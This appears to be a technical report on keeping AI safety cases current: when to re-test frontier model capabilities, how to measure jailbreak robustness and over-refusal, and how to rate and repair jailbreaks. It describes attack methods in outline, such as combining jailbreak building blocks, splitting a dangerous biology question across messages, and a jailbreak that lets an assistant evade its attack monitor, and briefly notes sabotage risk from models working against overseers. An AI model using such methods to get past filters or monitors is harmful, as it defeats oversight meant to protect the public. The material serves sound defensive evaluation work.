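Most of the techniques in the survey improved a model as much as increasing its training compute more than fivefold would. They were also cheap. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's compute, so a technique costing 0.01% of that would cost $5,000. A provider therefore can't assume that only other large companies will extend what its model can do.

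The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and they warn that the original researchers may have chosen tests that made their techniques look better. One estimate was 1.2 million times, in a set that they say contains implausibly high values. Many of the gains are also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps with little besides arithmetic. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and providers now build web browsing and step-by-step reasoning into their products before release, so nobody will get those gains again by adding them later.

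A case from 2026 shows that a risk rating can rise without a new model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Two weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it did. OpenAI said that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company attributes the new rating to additional evidence and doesn't claim that the model improved in those two weeks. The case is therefore better evidence about the effort that goes into testing than about gains after release, but the two are hard to separate in practice because weak tests and later improvements in scaffolding both leave a company with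 too low an estimate of what its model can do.

The European Commission's Code of Practice requires testers to draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the misusers they are worried about could, and to give it the tools and software they expect it to have in use. For the example company, the cyber testers should therefore use the best agent software that anyone can download and as much running time as a paying user can buy.

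### Testing by date or by event

The company can re-test on fixed dates or whenever something relevant happens, and each method misses things that the other would catch.

Re-testing on fixed dates catches changes that nobody noticed or reported. It also lets the company book testers in advance, which matters when only a few people can do the work. But a tool that the product team adds a week after a test goes unexamined until the next one, and the company fully re-tests systems even when they haven't changed.

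Event triggers are faster and waste less, but they depend on somebody having listed the event in the register of assumptions and somebody else reporting it. The people who know that a change is coming often want to launch it, which gives them a reason to describe it as minor. Small changes can also add up. Ten updates that each make the assistant 7% more capable almost double its ability (1.07^10 ≈ 1.97), even though none of them looks worth a test on its own. The company should therefore compare each new version with the last one that was fully tested, not with the previous update.

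Some gains in capability involve no action by the company. As Stelling and colleagues point out, better scaffolding written by outsiders can be enough to make new safeguards necessary. To trigger a test after such a gain, the company has to notice it by monitoring outside sources, and it will miss some. The company therefore needs both scheduled and event-triggered tests, with the next test due on the set date or at the triggering event, whichever comes first.

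### What the Code requires

The Code combines dates and events, and companies that haven't signed it can still copy its rules.

- Light tests (Measure 1.2). Signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, at trigger points throughout the model's life. They can define these points by time, training computing, stage of development, user access, computing per answer, or what the model has access to. They have to justify the choice in their Framework, the document that sets out how they manage systemic risk. Depending on the results, they then broaden or deepen the assessment or run the full process.
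- Framework assessment (Measure 1.3). Signatories check the Framework at least every 12 months, counting from the day they put the model on the market. They do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework or their adherence to it, or will do so. The assessment covers whether the Framework suits the models they expect to have over the next 12 months, and whether they have followed it.
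- Model Report every six months (Measure 7.6). If a model is among the provider's most capable on the market, the AI Office gets an updated report on it at least every six months. This requires the full assessment process, although the provider can reuse any part that is still appropriate.
- Earlier updates (Measure 7.6). Signatories also update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. Besides the grounds described earlier, such as new tools, these include further training, new uses and near misses. The provider has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, however, the provider has to complete both the assessment and the report before it puts the change on the market.

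The six-month rule has three exceptions. A provider can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will go on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the provider has identified. To count as similarly safe or safer, the model must, among other things, score no higher than an already assessed model on light tests, within a negligible margin of error.

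The first exception needs the most care, because a provider can't know that a model's capabilities are unchanged without testing it. In the case of the longer test runs, for example, the company's records would have shown the same model with the same tools, and the company would have claimed the exception in good faith. A sensible reading of the exception would require a provider to at least repeat its light tests, using current scaffolding, before relying on it.

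### What the companies' own frameworks say

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes how these policies commit companies to testing whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability. The policies differ on how often companies must repeat these tests.

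| | Regular interval | Events that bring it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Model Report at least every 6 months for the most capable models; Framework assessment at least every 12 months | Reasonable grounds to think that the risk justification or the Framework no longer holds |
| Anthropic | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | A significantly more capable public model; an internal model with significantly greater risks |
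| OpenAI | Decides at least every 6 months whether to update reports on its most capable models; framework assessment at least every 12 months | Further training that changes capabilities; new integrations that increase risk |

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective 8 July requires each Risk Report to cover every model in public use on a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than it has already analysed publicly. On a plain reading, adding a new tool to an existing model does not require a separate analysis. If Anthropic added one just after a report's cut-off date, about seven months could pass before the next report had to cover it.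 Anthropic may well test the tool internally much earlier.

The OpenAI row relies on a secondary account, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It describes a duty to reconsider the reports every six months, which seems weaker than the Code's duty to provide updated reports. The difference may be small, because the Code doesn't require an update if nothing has changed.

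OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must go through a safety review before it moves to the next stage. These reviews can't catch capability gains that come after the last review, so the company also monitors models in most internal and external settings. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets its capability thresholds, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

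Google DeepMind is harder to place on this scale. In November 2026, Business Standard described the company's methods as including automated safety evaluations and manual red-teaming by specialist teams, but we can't tell from these methods how often the company repeats its tests. The Code's six-month and twelve-month limits apply to any provider that has signed it, whatever the provider's own framework contains.

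All these intervals limit how old a written argument can get. A company can test every night and publish twice a year, so the intervals are weak evidence of how often anyone tests. They also come without a calculation showing why six months is short enough.

### Working out an interval

The right interval between tests depends on how fast the ability is growing, how large the safety margin is and how long a repair takes. The safety margin is the distance between the measured level of a risk and the level the company considers unacceptable. Davidson and colleagues suggested such a margin so that protective measures start before a model becomes dangerous. The Code also requires one, and it has to allow for later gains in capability, tests that understate what the model can do, and people getting round the safeguards.

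Suppose the assistant succeeds half the time on break-ins that would take a skilled person two hours. The company has decided that, with its present monitor, four hours would be unacceptable. The margin is then a factor of m = 2. If the ability doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t days, so it reaches the unacceptable level after d × log2(m) days, where log2(m) is the number of doublings in the margin. By then a stronger safeguard has to be working. If the lead time for that is L days, the company must discover the need for action within

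d × log2(m) − L days

of its last test.

For d, the company can use a published trend. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which each AI model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that this length doubles every 89 days based on the trend since 2024, every 131 days since 2023 and about every 196 days since 2019. The table assumes a lead time of 45 days.

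| Doubling time | Time to find the problem, margin of 2 | Time to find the problem, margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 44 days | 133 days |
| 131 days | 86 days | 217 days |
| 196 days | 151 days | 347 days |

With a margin of two, all the times are shorter than six months. Raising the margin to four adds one doubling time, which brings the total above six months at the two slower rates but not at the fastest. For a six-month interval to be safe, the margin has to be about 5.9 at the fastest rate and 2.2 at the slowest.

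Because its assistant can already handle two-hour break-ins, the company would have to change the system to get a margin of four. It could improve the monitor until the unacceptable level rose to eight hours, or restrict the code tool until the assistant could handle only one-hour break-ins. Writing the margin into a policy would not be enough. A wider margin requires the company to put safeguards in place earlier.

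The company also cannot repeat the 44-day interval indefinitely. If growth follows the fastest trend, the margin will have shrunk from 2 to about 1.4 by the test on day 44. That leaves 45 days before the unacceptable level, and a repair takes 45 days, so the company has to start the repair that day. It should recalculate the deadline after every test. Once the margin falls below 2^(L/d), about 1.4 here, there is no time to run another test before starting a repair.

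The tests also take time. The Code treats at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most full evaluations. To have a result by day 44, the company would have to start on day 16, and its testers would hardly do anything else. Light tests solve most of this problem. The company can run its 50 practice break-ins automatically every week and do the full evaluation only when the results change or a listed event occurs. If the results change, it should start work on the stronger monitor immediately rather than wait four weeks for confirmation.

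A weekly run of 50 tasks is noisy. If the system succeeds on 20 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. Running each task several times and comparing results task by task with earlier runs makes a real change easier to see.

### How far to trust the calculation

The biggest problem with using METR's trend is that it tracks a series of new models, while the company's system may keep the same model for a year. That system can improve only through tools, scaffolding, computing power and further training, so its ability may grow much more slowly than the trend. The trend fits better if the company switches to its supplier's newest model every few months. In either case, the company's own test history is a better guide once it includes a few results from the same tasks.

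METR also measures ability, and harm needn't rise in step with it. Suppose every server worth attacking takes a skilled person at least six hours to break into. An increase from two hours to four would then add little danger, but one from four to eight would add a lot. The 50% success rate is also arbitrary. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who can try ten times will get in about 65% of the time.

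The trend has become harder to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that range. METR had already corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Even if the correction took the full 20% off the end of a two-year series and nothing off the start, an 89-day doubling time would lengthen by only about four days, to 93.

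Jumps in capability matter much more, because the formula assumes steady growth. If a new code tool makes the assistant 50% more capable the day after a test, the margin of 2 drops to 1.33. At the fastest rate of growth, the assistant would then reach the unacceptable level in 37 days, and a repair takes 45. The company would be in the same position if the test had drawn out only two-thirds of the assistant's real ability. With a margin of 4, the same jump would leave the company 81 days to discover the problem before it had to start the repair. The company can avoid the jumps it causes itself by testing every new tool before launch, as the Code requires for deliberate changes to a model. A wider margin is the main protection against jumps from outside.

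The formula is therefore most useful for ruling out schedules. For a company with a margin of two and a 45-day lead time, it rules out a six-month interval under all three of METR's doubling times, but it can't show that a 44-day interval is safe.

It also suits only one of the company's three risks. The risk of data leaks depends mainly on which data stores the assistant can reach, and that changes on known days. For biological weapons, no accepted measure doubles at a known rate, and task length on computer work is a poor substitute. The head of biosecurity can treat the remaining margin like any other quantity without a usable indicator, relying on written expert judgement and early reviews, and can test after every listed event.

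### When the test has reached its ceiling

Suppose the assistant eventually completes 48 of the 50 practice break-ins. The score then gives only a lower limit on what the assistant can do, because even a version twice as capable could add only two more. With the score barely rising, the formula will wrongly suggest that progress has slowed and that tests can be further apart. METR's readings above 16 hours have the same problem, since a model that completes nearly all the longest tasks might manage tasks of 20 hours or 100.

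Before building anything new, the company should check that the high score is real. The test questions may have ended up in the model's training data, or the answers may be available in the test environment. In a paper that Business Standard reported on in November 2026, Anthropic warned of both problems and recommended new and varied test data. Overstating a model's abilities is safer than understating them, but it can still lead the company to pay for safeguards it doesn't need. A false full score also prevents the test from showing later gains, as a real one would.

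If the score is real, the obvious step is to add harder tasks. These are expensive because people have to do them too, and timing three experts on each of ten 40-hour tasks takes 1,200 hours. The company should run the old and new tasks on the same version of the assistant at least once, or it won't be able to tell whether a higher score comes from greater ability or from the change of test.

Meanwhile, the testers can still learn from the old tasks if they record more than success or failure. They can measure how long each break-in takes, what it costs, and whether it works on the first attempt. An assistant that finishes 48 tasks in forty minutes each is more useful to an attacker than one that gets the same score but needs six hours for each. The testers can also remove hints or cut the computing budget until the assistant starts failing again.

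At some point it is more honest to stop claiming that the system lacks the ability. Anthropic partly did this when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. Rather than rely solely on capability assessments, it committed to writing sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. These reports cover the danger that a model works against the people who oversee it. In its current policy, Anthropic also concedes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks developers for a strong overall argument instead.

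The example company can do this with its cyber entry by assuming the assistant completes every break-in it attempts. The required stop rate then rises to 1 − 0.02 ÷ 1, or 98%. The monitor stops 92%, so it lets through four times as many attacks as the limit allows.

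## Re-testing safeguards and rating new weaknesses

If the company assumes that its assistant can complete every break-in, its cyber risk depends entirely on the monitor, so the 92% stop rate needs as much scrutiny as the capability scores. That figure came from attack sessions the company staged using methods its staff already knew. Real attackers can use other methods and try again after a failure.

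### What to measure

The company should track the share of attacks that succeed, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, and the rate of false refusals.

A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. Suppose a test report says that attackers with ten tries got a forbidden answer half the time. If each try is independent and has the same chance p of working, then

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%.

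One supplier could advertise a 50% success rate and another 6.7%, and their safeguards could be equally strong.

Converting a ten-try success rate to a single-try rate is unreliable if some requests get through much more easily than others. If half the requests always get through and the rest never do, the success rate is 50% after one try and still 50% after ten. A 50% success rate after ten tries could therefore mean a single-try rate anywhere from 6.7% to 50%, or outside that range if attackers learn from their failures. It is safer to test with as many tries as an attacker could make and to publish the results after, say, one, ten and a hundred.

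Some public results now include the number of attempts. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a company that also tests models privately for AI developers, launched a public tracker that it says it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often models gave way to hidden instructions "within 15 attacks", which was 2.3% of the time for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attacks were independent, the rates for a single attack would be about 0.16% and 17%, so reporting only the single-attack rate would make Nemotron's result sound much less alarming.

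The company's data-leak entry has this problem. Three of 1,000 test pages caused a leak, but the entry doesn't say how often the assistant opened each page. If every visit to a malicious page has a 0.3% chance of causing a leak, a page that 500 users open has a 78% chance of causing at least one. If instead those three pages cause a leak every time, an attacker who has one of them needs only one visitor. The company can find out which is true by having the assistant open each page many times.

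Defences tested only against known attacks often fail against attackers who adapt. Ordinary safety tests, which involve no attacker, are even weaker evidence that a defence will hold. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, compared 39 models' safety ratings in normal use with their scores under jailbreak attack, and all of them did worse under attack.

Measuring the cost or time needed to find a jailbreak can show progress that a pass-or-fail test would miss. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that testers had broken every leading model, but that the time needed had risen on some models from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

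A safeguard that blocks everything would do perfectly on both measures, so the company also has to count false refusals. Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark does this with a method that still works. It pairs every harmful request with a similar harmless one and gives each model separate scores for risk and over-refusal. *FORTRESS* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had a low risk score but the highest over-refusal score.

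An average over all traffic hides how often a filter blocks harmless questions on a sensitive subject. Suppose the assistant handles two million messages a day, of which 20,000 are biology questions and ten of those are dangerous. A filter that wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless biology questions blocks about 400 of them a day to catch at most ten dangerous ones. Those 400 are only 0.02% of all messages, but a biology teacher would have about one in every 50 harmless questions blocked.

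### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, compared the safeguards of four flagship models in June and July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

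The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request against four models would have taken 2.16 million trials, so the team narrowed the field in three stages:

1. Each attack faced eight requests per area and went forward in that area only if it worked on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and again had to work on at least half.
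3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests in the area. An attack that worked on at least 75% of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and area.

The early stages probably discarded few effective attacks, because an attack that works on 75% of requests would fail the first stage only about 3% of the time.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
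|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The cost figures for the two models that withstood the attacks come from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They are useful for comparing models but aren't market prices.

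Expertise made a big difference. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about 2% to 46%. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to either model, and tailored attacks would probably do better. A company that tests only with random combinations will badly underestimate what a skilled person can do.

The counts may also be too low, because an automated grader identified the harmful answers and missed some. Compared with human judgements, it missed 23.6% of successful attacks overall and about a third in biology, but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed ones. If the biology misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and wouldn't count as universal. They can't have been spread that evenly, because the expert attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks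 on the older Grok 4.3. Still, Grok 4.5's zero in biology is less reliable than a zero in cyber would be, because the grader missed only 11.4% of successful cyber attacks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge the missed cases but argue that they don't change the ranking of the models, which seems right given how large the gaps are.

#### What "none" does not show

FAR.AI's building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and the random search tried 1,000 of them. It found no universal jailbreak, but that result is statistically compatible with up to about 0.3% of all combinations, or some 300,000, being universal jailbreaks.

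The $14,200 figure is similarly limited because it is a lower bound that depends on how long FAR.AI searched. A longer unsuccessful search would have produced a higher figure for the same model. The true cost could be slightly above the bound or far above it.

The attacks were also fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because running them at this scale would cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so the omission matters most for the two models that came out best. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

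For the example company, the biggest gap is that FAR.AI tested the models only in plain conversations, without tools or surrounding agent software. Even if the company licensed Claude Fable 5, it would learn little from the result about an assistant that runs code and nothing about hidden instructions on web pages.

#### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published the results with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that stop every known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI says that a model that fails certainly lacks state-of-the-art security, but one that passes may still be insecure.

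"State of the art" here means defences that several developers have described publicly and already use. That is closer to what the EU's Code of Practice calls best practice, so a signatory could meet FAR.AI's standard and still fall short of the Code's. The standard is better used to show when somebody needs to act, because if the company's assistant fails, it has a problem that other providers have already solved. An assistant that passes still needs to be tested by the skilled testers.

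### Turning testers' hours into a running estimate of risk

The number of jailbreaks doesn't measure how much harm they are likely to cause. Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer can use the hours testers spend to estimate risk and keep that estimate up to date. They define a universal jailbreak more strictly than FAR.AI does, as an easy, repeatable way to get the same answers that unrestricted access would give.

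For the biology risk, the company would proceed as follows:

1. Experts write a representative set of dangerous requests. The company has 50.
2. Testers try to get useful answers and record their hours. Graders mark each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards. This gives a curve for each tester, with hours spent on one axis and requests answered on the other.
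3. The company adds time for account bans. It doesn't actually ban the testers, because that would waste their time, but it tells them when it would have done so. A separate team measures how long a banned user needs to get a new account.
4. The company combines the curves into an estimate of how long it takes to get past the safeguards for any given number of requests.
5. Experts estimate how many novices try to cause this harm each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given number of hours, both without the assistant and with a version that has no safeguards.
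6. The company adds the evasion time to the novice's work and recalculates the chance of success. The extra risk from the assistant is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

In a hypothetical test that runs longer than the original 80 hours, the testers need 150 hours on average to get useful answers to all 50 requests, or three hours per request. They would have been banned once every three requests, and getting a new account takes six hours, so bans add two hours per request, for a total of five.

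Suppose a novice with an unrestricted assistant would make one request for every five hours of work. The safeguards then double the time needed, so someone willing to spend 1,000 hours gets only 500 hours of work done. Their chance of success is therefore the same as an unrestricted user's after 500 hours.

| Hours a novice will spend | Share of novices | Chance of success with no assistant | With no safeguards | With safeguards |
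|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 500 | 30% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 5% | 2% |

With ten attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks with no assistant is 10 × (0.30 × 0.002 + 0.10 × 0.01) = 0.016 a year. The same calculation gives 0.140 with an unrestricted assistant and 0.035 with a safeguarded one. The safeguarded assistant therefore adds 0.019 successful attacks a year, or about one every 53 years. Multiplying this rate by the average damage per attack gives the expected harm.

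Now the company can update the estimate whenever its testers learn something. The method in the preprint described earlier got six useful answers out of the assistant in an afternoon. If the afternoon was four hours long and nobody would have been banned, the evasion time falls from five hours per request to 40 minutes. If we draw straight lines between the chances in the table and assume that nobody could succeed in 125 hours, the extra risk rises to 0.099 a year, or about one attack every ten years. If the company had set its limit at 0.05, it would now be at about twice the limit. If the evasion time had fallen only to three hours, the extra risk would have been 0.045, close enough to the limit that the company should already be working on a repair.

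The level of risk depends heavily on guesses. Nobody knows whether two, ten or fifty novices make a serious attempt each year. The fivefold increase from 0.019 to 0.099 is more reliable, because the number of attempts and the damage per attack cancel out of the ratio. It still depends on how long novices persist and how their chances of success grow with time. Clymer and colleagues call their method "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and warn that if developers make every guess pessimistic, the estimates will "cry wolf".

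The paper recommends testing continuously after release, for instance through a bounty programme, because it is difficult to estimate the risk between occasional tests. To check that its one-month limit on repairs is short enough, the paper simulates a sudden failure of every safeguard. In the paper's example, the yearly risk takes three months to exceed the threshold. The paper leaves open how to handle threats that can do serious harm within days, such as data leaks, where one malicious page can do all its damage in a single visit.

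### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a US government directive about a reported jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Fable 5's suspension as brief and driven by export controls. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was bringing Fable 5 back, and by 3 July the model was available worldwide, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026).

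Whether withdrawing a model is a proportionate response to a jailbreak depends on what the jailbreak gave an attacker that other tools didn't. Anthropic doesn't describe the reported jailbreak in the post it published after Fable 5's return, so readers can't tell from it how dangerous the jailbreak was. The post also doesn't mention Mythos 5. Anthropic says that there was no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity, and that one would let developers and governments discuss the risks in consistent terms.

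The post does explain what Fable 5's cyber filters are meant to stop. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a system, which security professionals also do with permission. Anthropic blocks these until it has better ways of limiting access to people it trusts.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic would like to allow many of these but still blocks a large share.
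- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws.

Anthropic uses "safety margin" to mean the range of fairly safe requests that it blocks anyway. In test scheduling, the term instead means a distance between two levels of risk. Anthropic blocks a wider range of these fairly safe requests for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false refusals to be more confident that the filters catch dangerous requests.

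The wider band also affects how to interpret a report that somebody has beaten the filters. If a user gets a low-risk request through, the filter has failed, but the user has gained little. The number of these failures will rise as the band widens, even if the filters block dangerous requests more reliably than before.

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after its return and found no universal jailbreak. This is weak evidence about the jailbreak reported in June, because one that worked on only a few kinds of request wouldn't have counted as universal.

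The case shows that a company that licenses its model can lose access for reasons unrelated to its own safeguards. A company that relies on jailbreak reports needs to be able to receive them and say quickly how serious each one is. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies what they have found, although companies can usually fix the problem once they know about it. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

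### Two scales for rating jailbreaks

Software security has a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which helps organisations decide which flaws to fix first. Two proposals from 2026 would create similar scales for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Anthropic included a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in its July post. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes how similar the two are but does not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version.

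| | Anthropic's draft CJS scale | Frontier Model Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain; breadth of that gain | Capability gain; capability scope |
| How soon it becomes a problem | Ease of weaponisation; discoverability | Ease of deployment; ease of discovery |
| Final rating | CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |
| If capability gain is zero | Scoring stops and the result is CJS-0 | The developer handles the flaw through its usual policies and standard security ratings |
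| Status | Early draft, open to feedback | Open for comments until 21 December 2026 |

On Anthropic's scale, each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but never lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to fix, or if it is more dangerous when combined with another known weakness.

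The Forum grades all four factors from 0 to 3. The ends of each range are as follows:

- Capability gain: 0 if the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models or tools, 3 if the model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards.
- Capability scope: 0 if it works only for one action or target, 3 if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.
- Ease of deployment: 0 if an expert has to steer it throughout, 3 if a novice can set off an automated attack with little effort.
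- Ease of discovery: 0 if finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or specialised infrastructure, 3 if anybody can look it up.

Capability gain has a special role in both proposals. Tom's Hardware describes it as both a floor and a ceiling for the Forum's other scores. A jailbreak falls outside the scale if attackers can get the same result elsewhere, even if the jailbreak is easy to find and use. For instance, black-market services already sell attacks that knock websites offline, so a model that only matches them gives attackers no capability gain.

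The severity of a jailbreak depends on what it lets a model do that other tools can't, so it changes as those tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A rating should therefore include its date and the tools that the assessors compared, so that readers can tell when it is out of date.

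The Forum advises against relying on its framework while it is still collecting comments. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test version 1.0 against different jailbreaks. The example company can try the framework on its own findings but shouldn't yet use it as the only basis for a decision.

#### Rating one finding

Suppose a bounty hunter sends the company a jailbreak that gets the assistant to attack systems without alerting the monitor. The security team runs the 50 practice break-ins with three setups. Free agent software running a freely downloadable model completes 8. The company's assistant completes 12 when jailbroken with the monitor on, and 20 with all safeguards off. The team then scores the finding on the Forum's scale.

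| Factor | What the team finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Four more break-ins than free tools manage, but eight fewer than the assistant manages without safeguards | 1 |
| Capability scope | The same jailbreak also gets the assistant to write malware | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | A novice can start it but has to step in when it stalls | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | The finder spent six weeks and a large sum on computing, and hasn't published it | 0 |

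Scores of 1 and 2 involve judgement. The team chose 1 for capability gain because the jailbreak gives an attacker only a third of the advantage that the unrestricted assistant would give over free tools.

The two severity scores add up to 4 out of 6 and the two likelihood scores to 2 out of 6. If someone posts the jailbreak online, the ease-of-discovery score rises to 3 and total likelihood to 5 out of 6, even though the jailbreak hasn't changed. The company should work out both sets of scores when the report arrives, so it doesn't have to start the assessment on the day of a leak.

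The rating can help the company decide whether this repair comes before others and how soon it is due, but it doesn't replace the register of assumptions. With this jailbreak, 12 of 50 attacks succeed and escape the monitor. That is 24%, and the limit is 2%, so the safeguard needs strengthening or replacing whatever the final rating is.

### When rivals are equally weak

Suppose a better free model appears a month later and completes the same 12 break-ins. The capability gain falls to zero and the finding no longer qualifies for a rating on the scale, even though the company's assistant is just as useful to an attacker as before.

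There is a reasonable case for a zero rating. If every attacker can switch to an equally good tool, fixing the jailbreak prevents no attacks and takes staff time that could go to fixing something worse. Blocking tasks that also help defenders can even do harm. Anthropic argues that if many widely available models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find it too, so that somebody can repair it.

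But not every attacker will switch. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, and may give up or attract enough attention to get caught before finding a weak one. Suppose 100 people a year would misuse the company's assistant through this jailbreak, and 30 of them would give up or get caught if the jailbreak stopped working. The repair would stop those 30 people, but the capability score is calculated as if it would stop none.

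The reasoning also fails when several companies use it at once. If two providers have the same weakness, each can rate its own jailbreak zero because attackers could use the other provider's model instead, and neither fixes the weakness. If both providers fixed it, attackers would lose both options. A zero rating is more defensible when the alternative is a model that people have already downloaded, because no provider can withdraw those copies.

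FAR.AI's Minimal Standard avoids this problem by comparing a model's safeguards with defences that other providers already use. Capability gain instead compares a jailbreak with the best help an attacker can get elsewhere, which often comes from the least protected model. A jailbreak can therefore rate zero on the Forum's scale while showing that the model fails FAR.AI's standard. In that case, the company knows that a better defence exists and can justify not having it only by pointing to its rivals' weaker safeguards.

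The Forum says that a zero rating doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless or that developers should ignore it. But a busy team may sort its list by rating and never get to the zeros. The company can help prevent this by keeping zero-rated findings in the register, testing them against its own limits, and rating them again whenever a rival fixes the same weakness or a free tool disappears.

Neither scale suits the company's other two risks, because both proposals cover only cyber jailbreaks. Comparison with rivals also makes no sense for data leaks. If a hidden instruction exposes the company's customer records, the harm is no smaller because a competitor's assistant would have exposed the competitor's records.

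## Choosing a new safeguard and replacing the old one

Two of the example company's safeguards are now past their limits. Its monitor stops 92% of attack sessions but needs to stop 98%, and anyone who splits a dangerous biology question into harmless-looking parts can get useful answers from the assistant in an afternoon. The company has five ways to respond, which differ in how quickly they work and how long they last.

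- Patch the safeguard. The company trains its biology filter on the new attack and changes nothing else. This may take only days and rarely disturbs other users, but an attacker may get through again by rewording the attack. Patches suit a slip in a sound design.
- Replace it. A filter that reads each message separately can't recognise a question spread over six messages, however many examples the company trains it on. When the design is at fault, patches don't last. Replacement is usually slowest, and the new safeguard may lack some of the old one's strengths.
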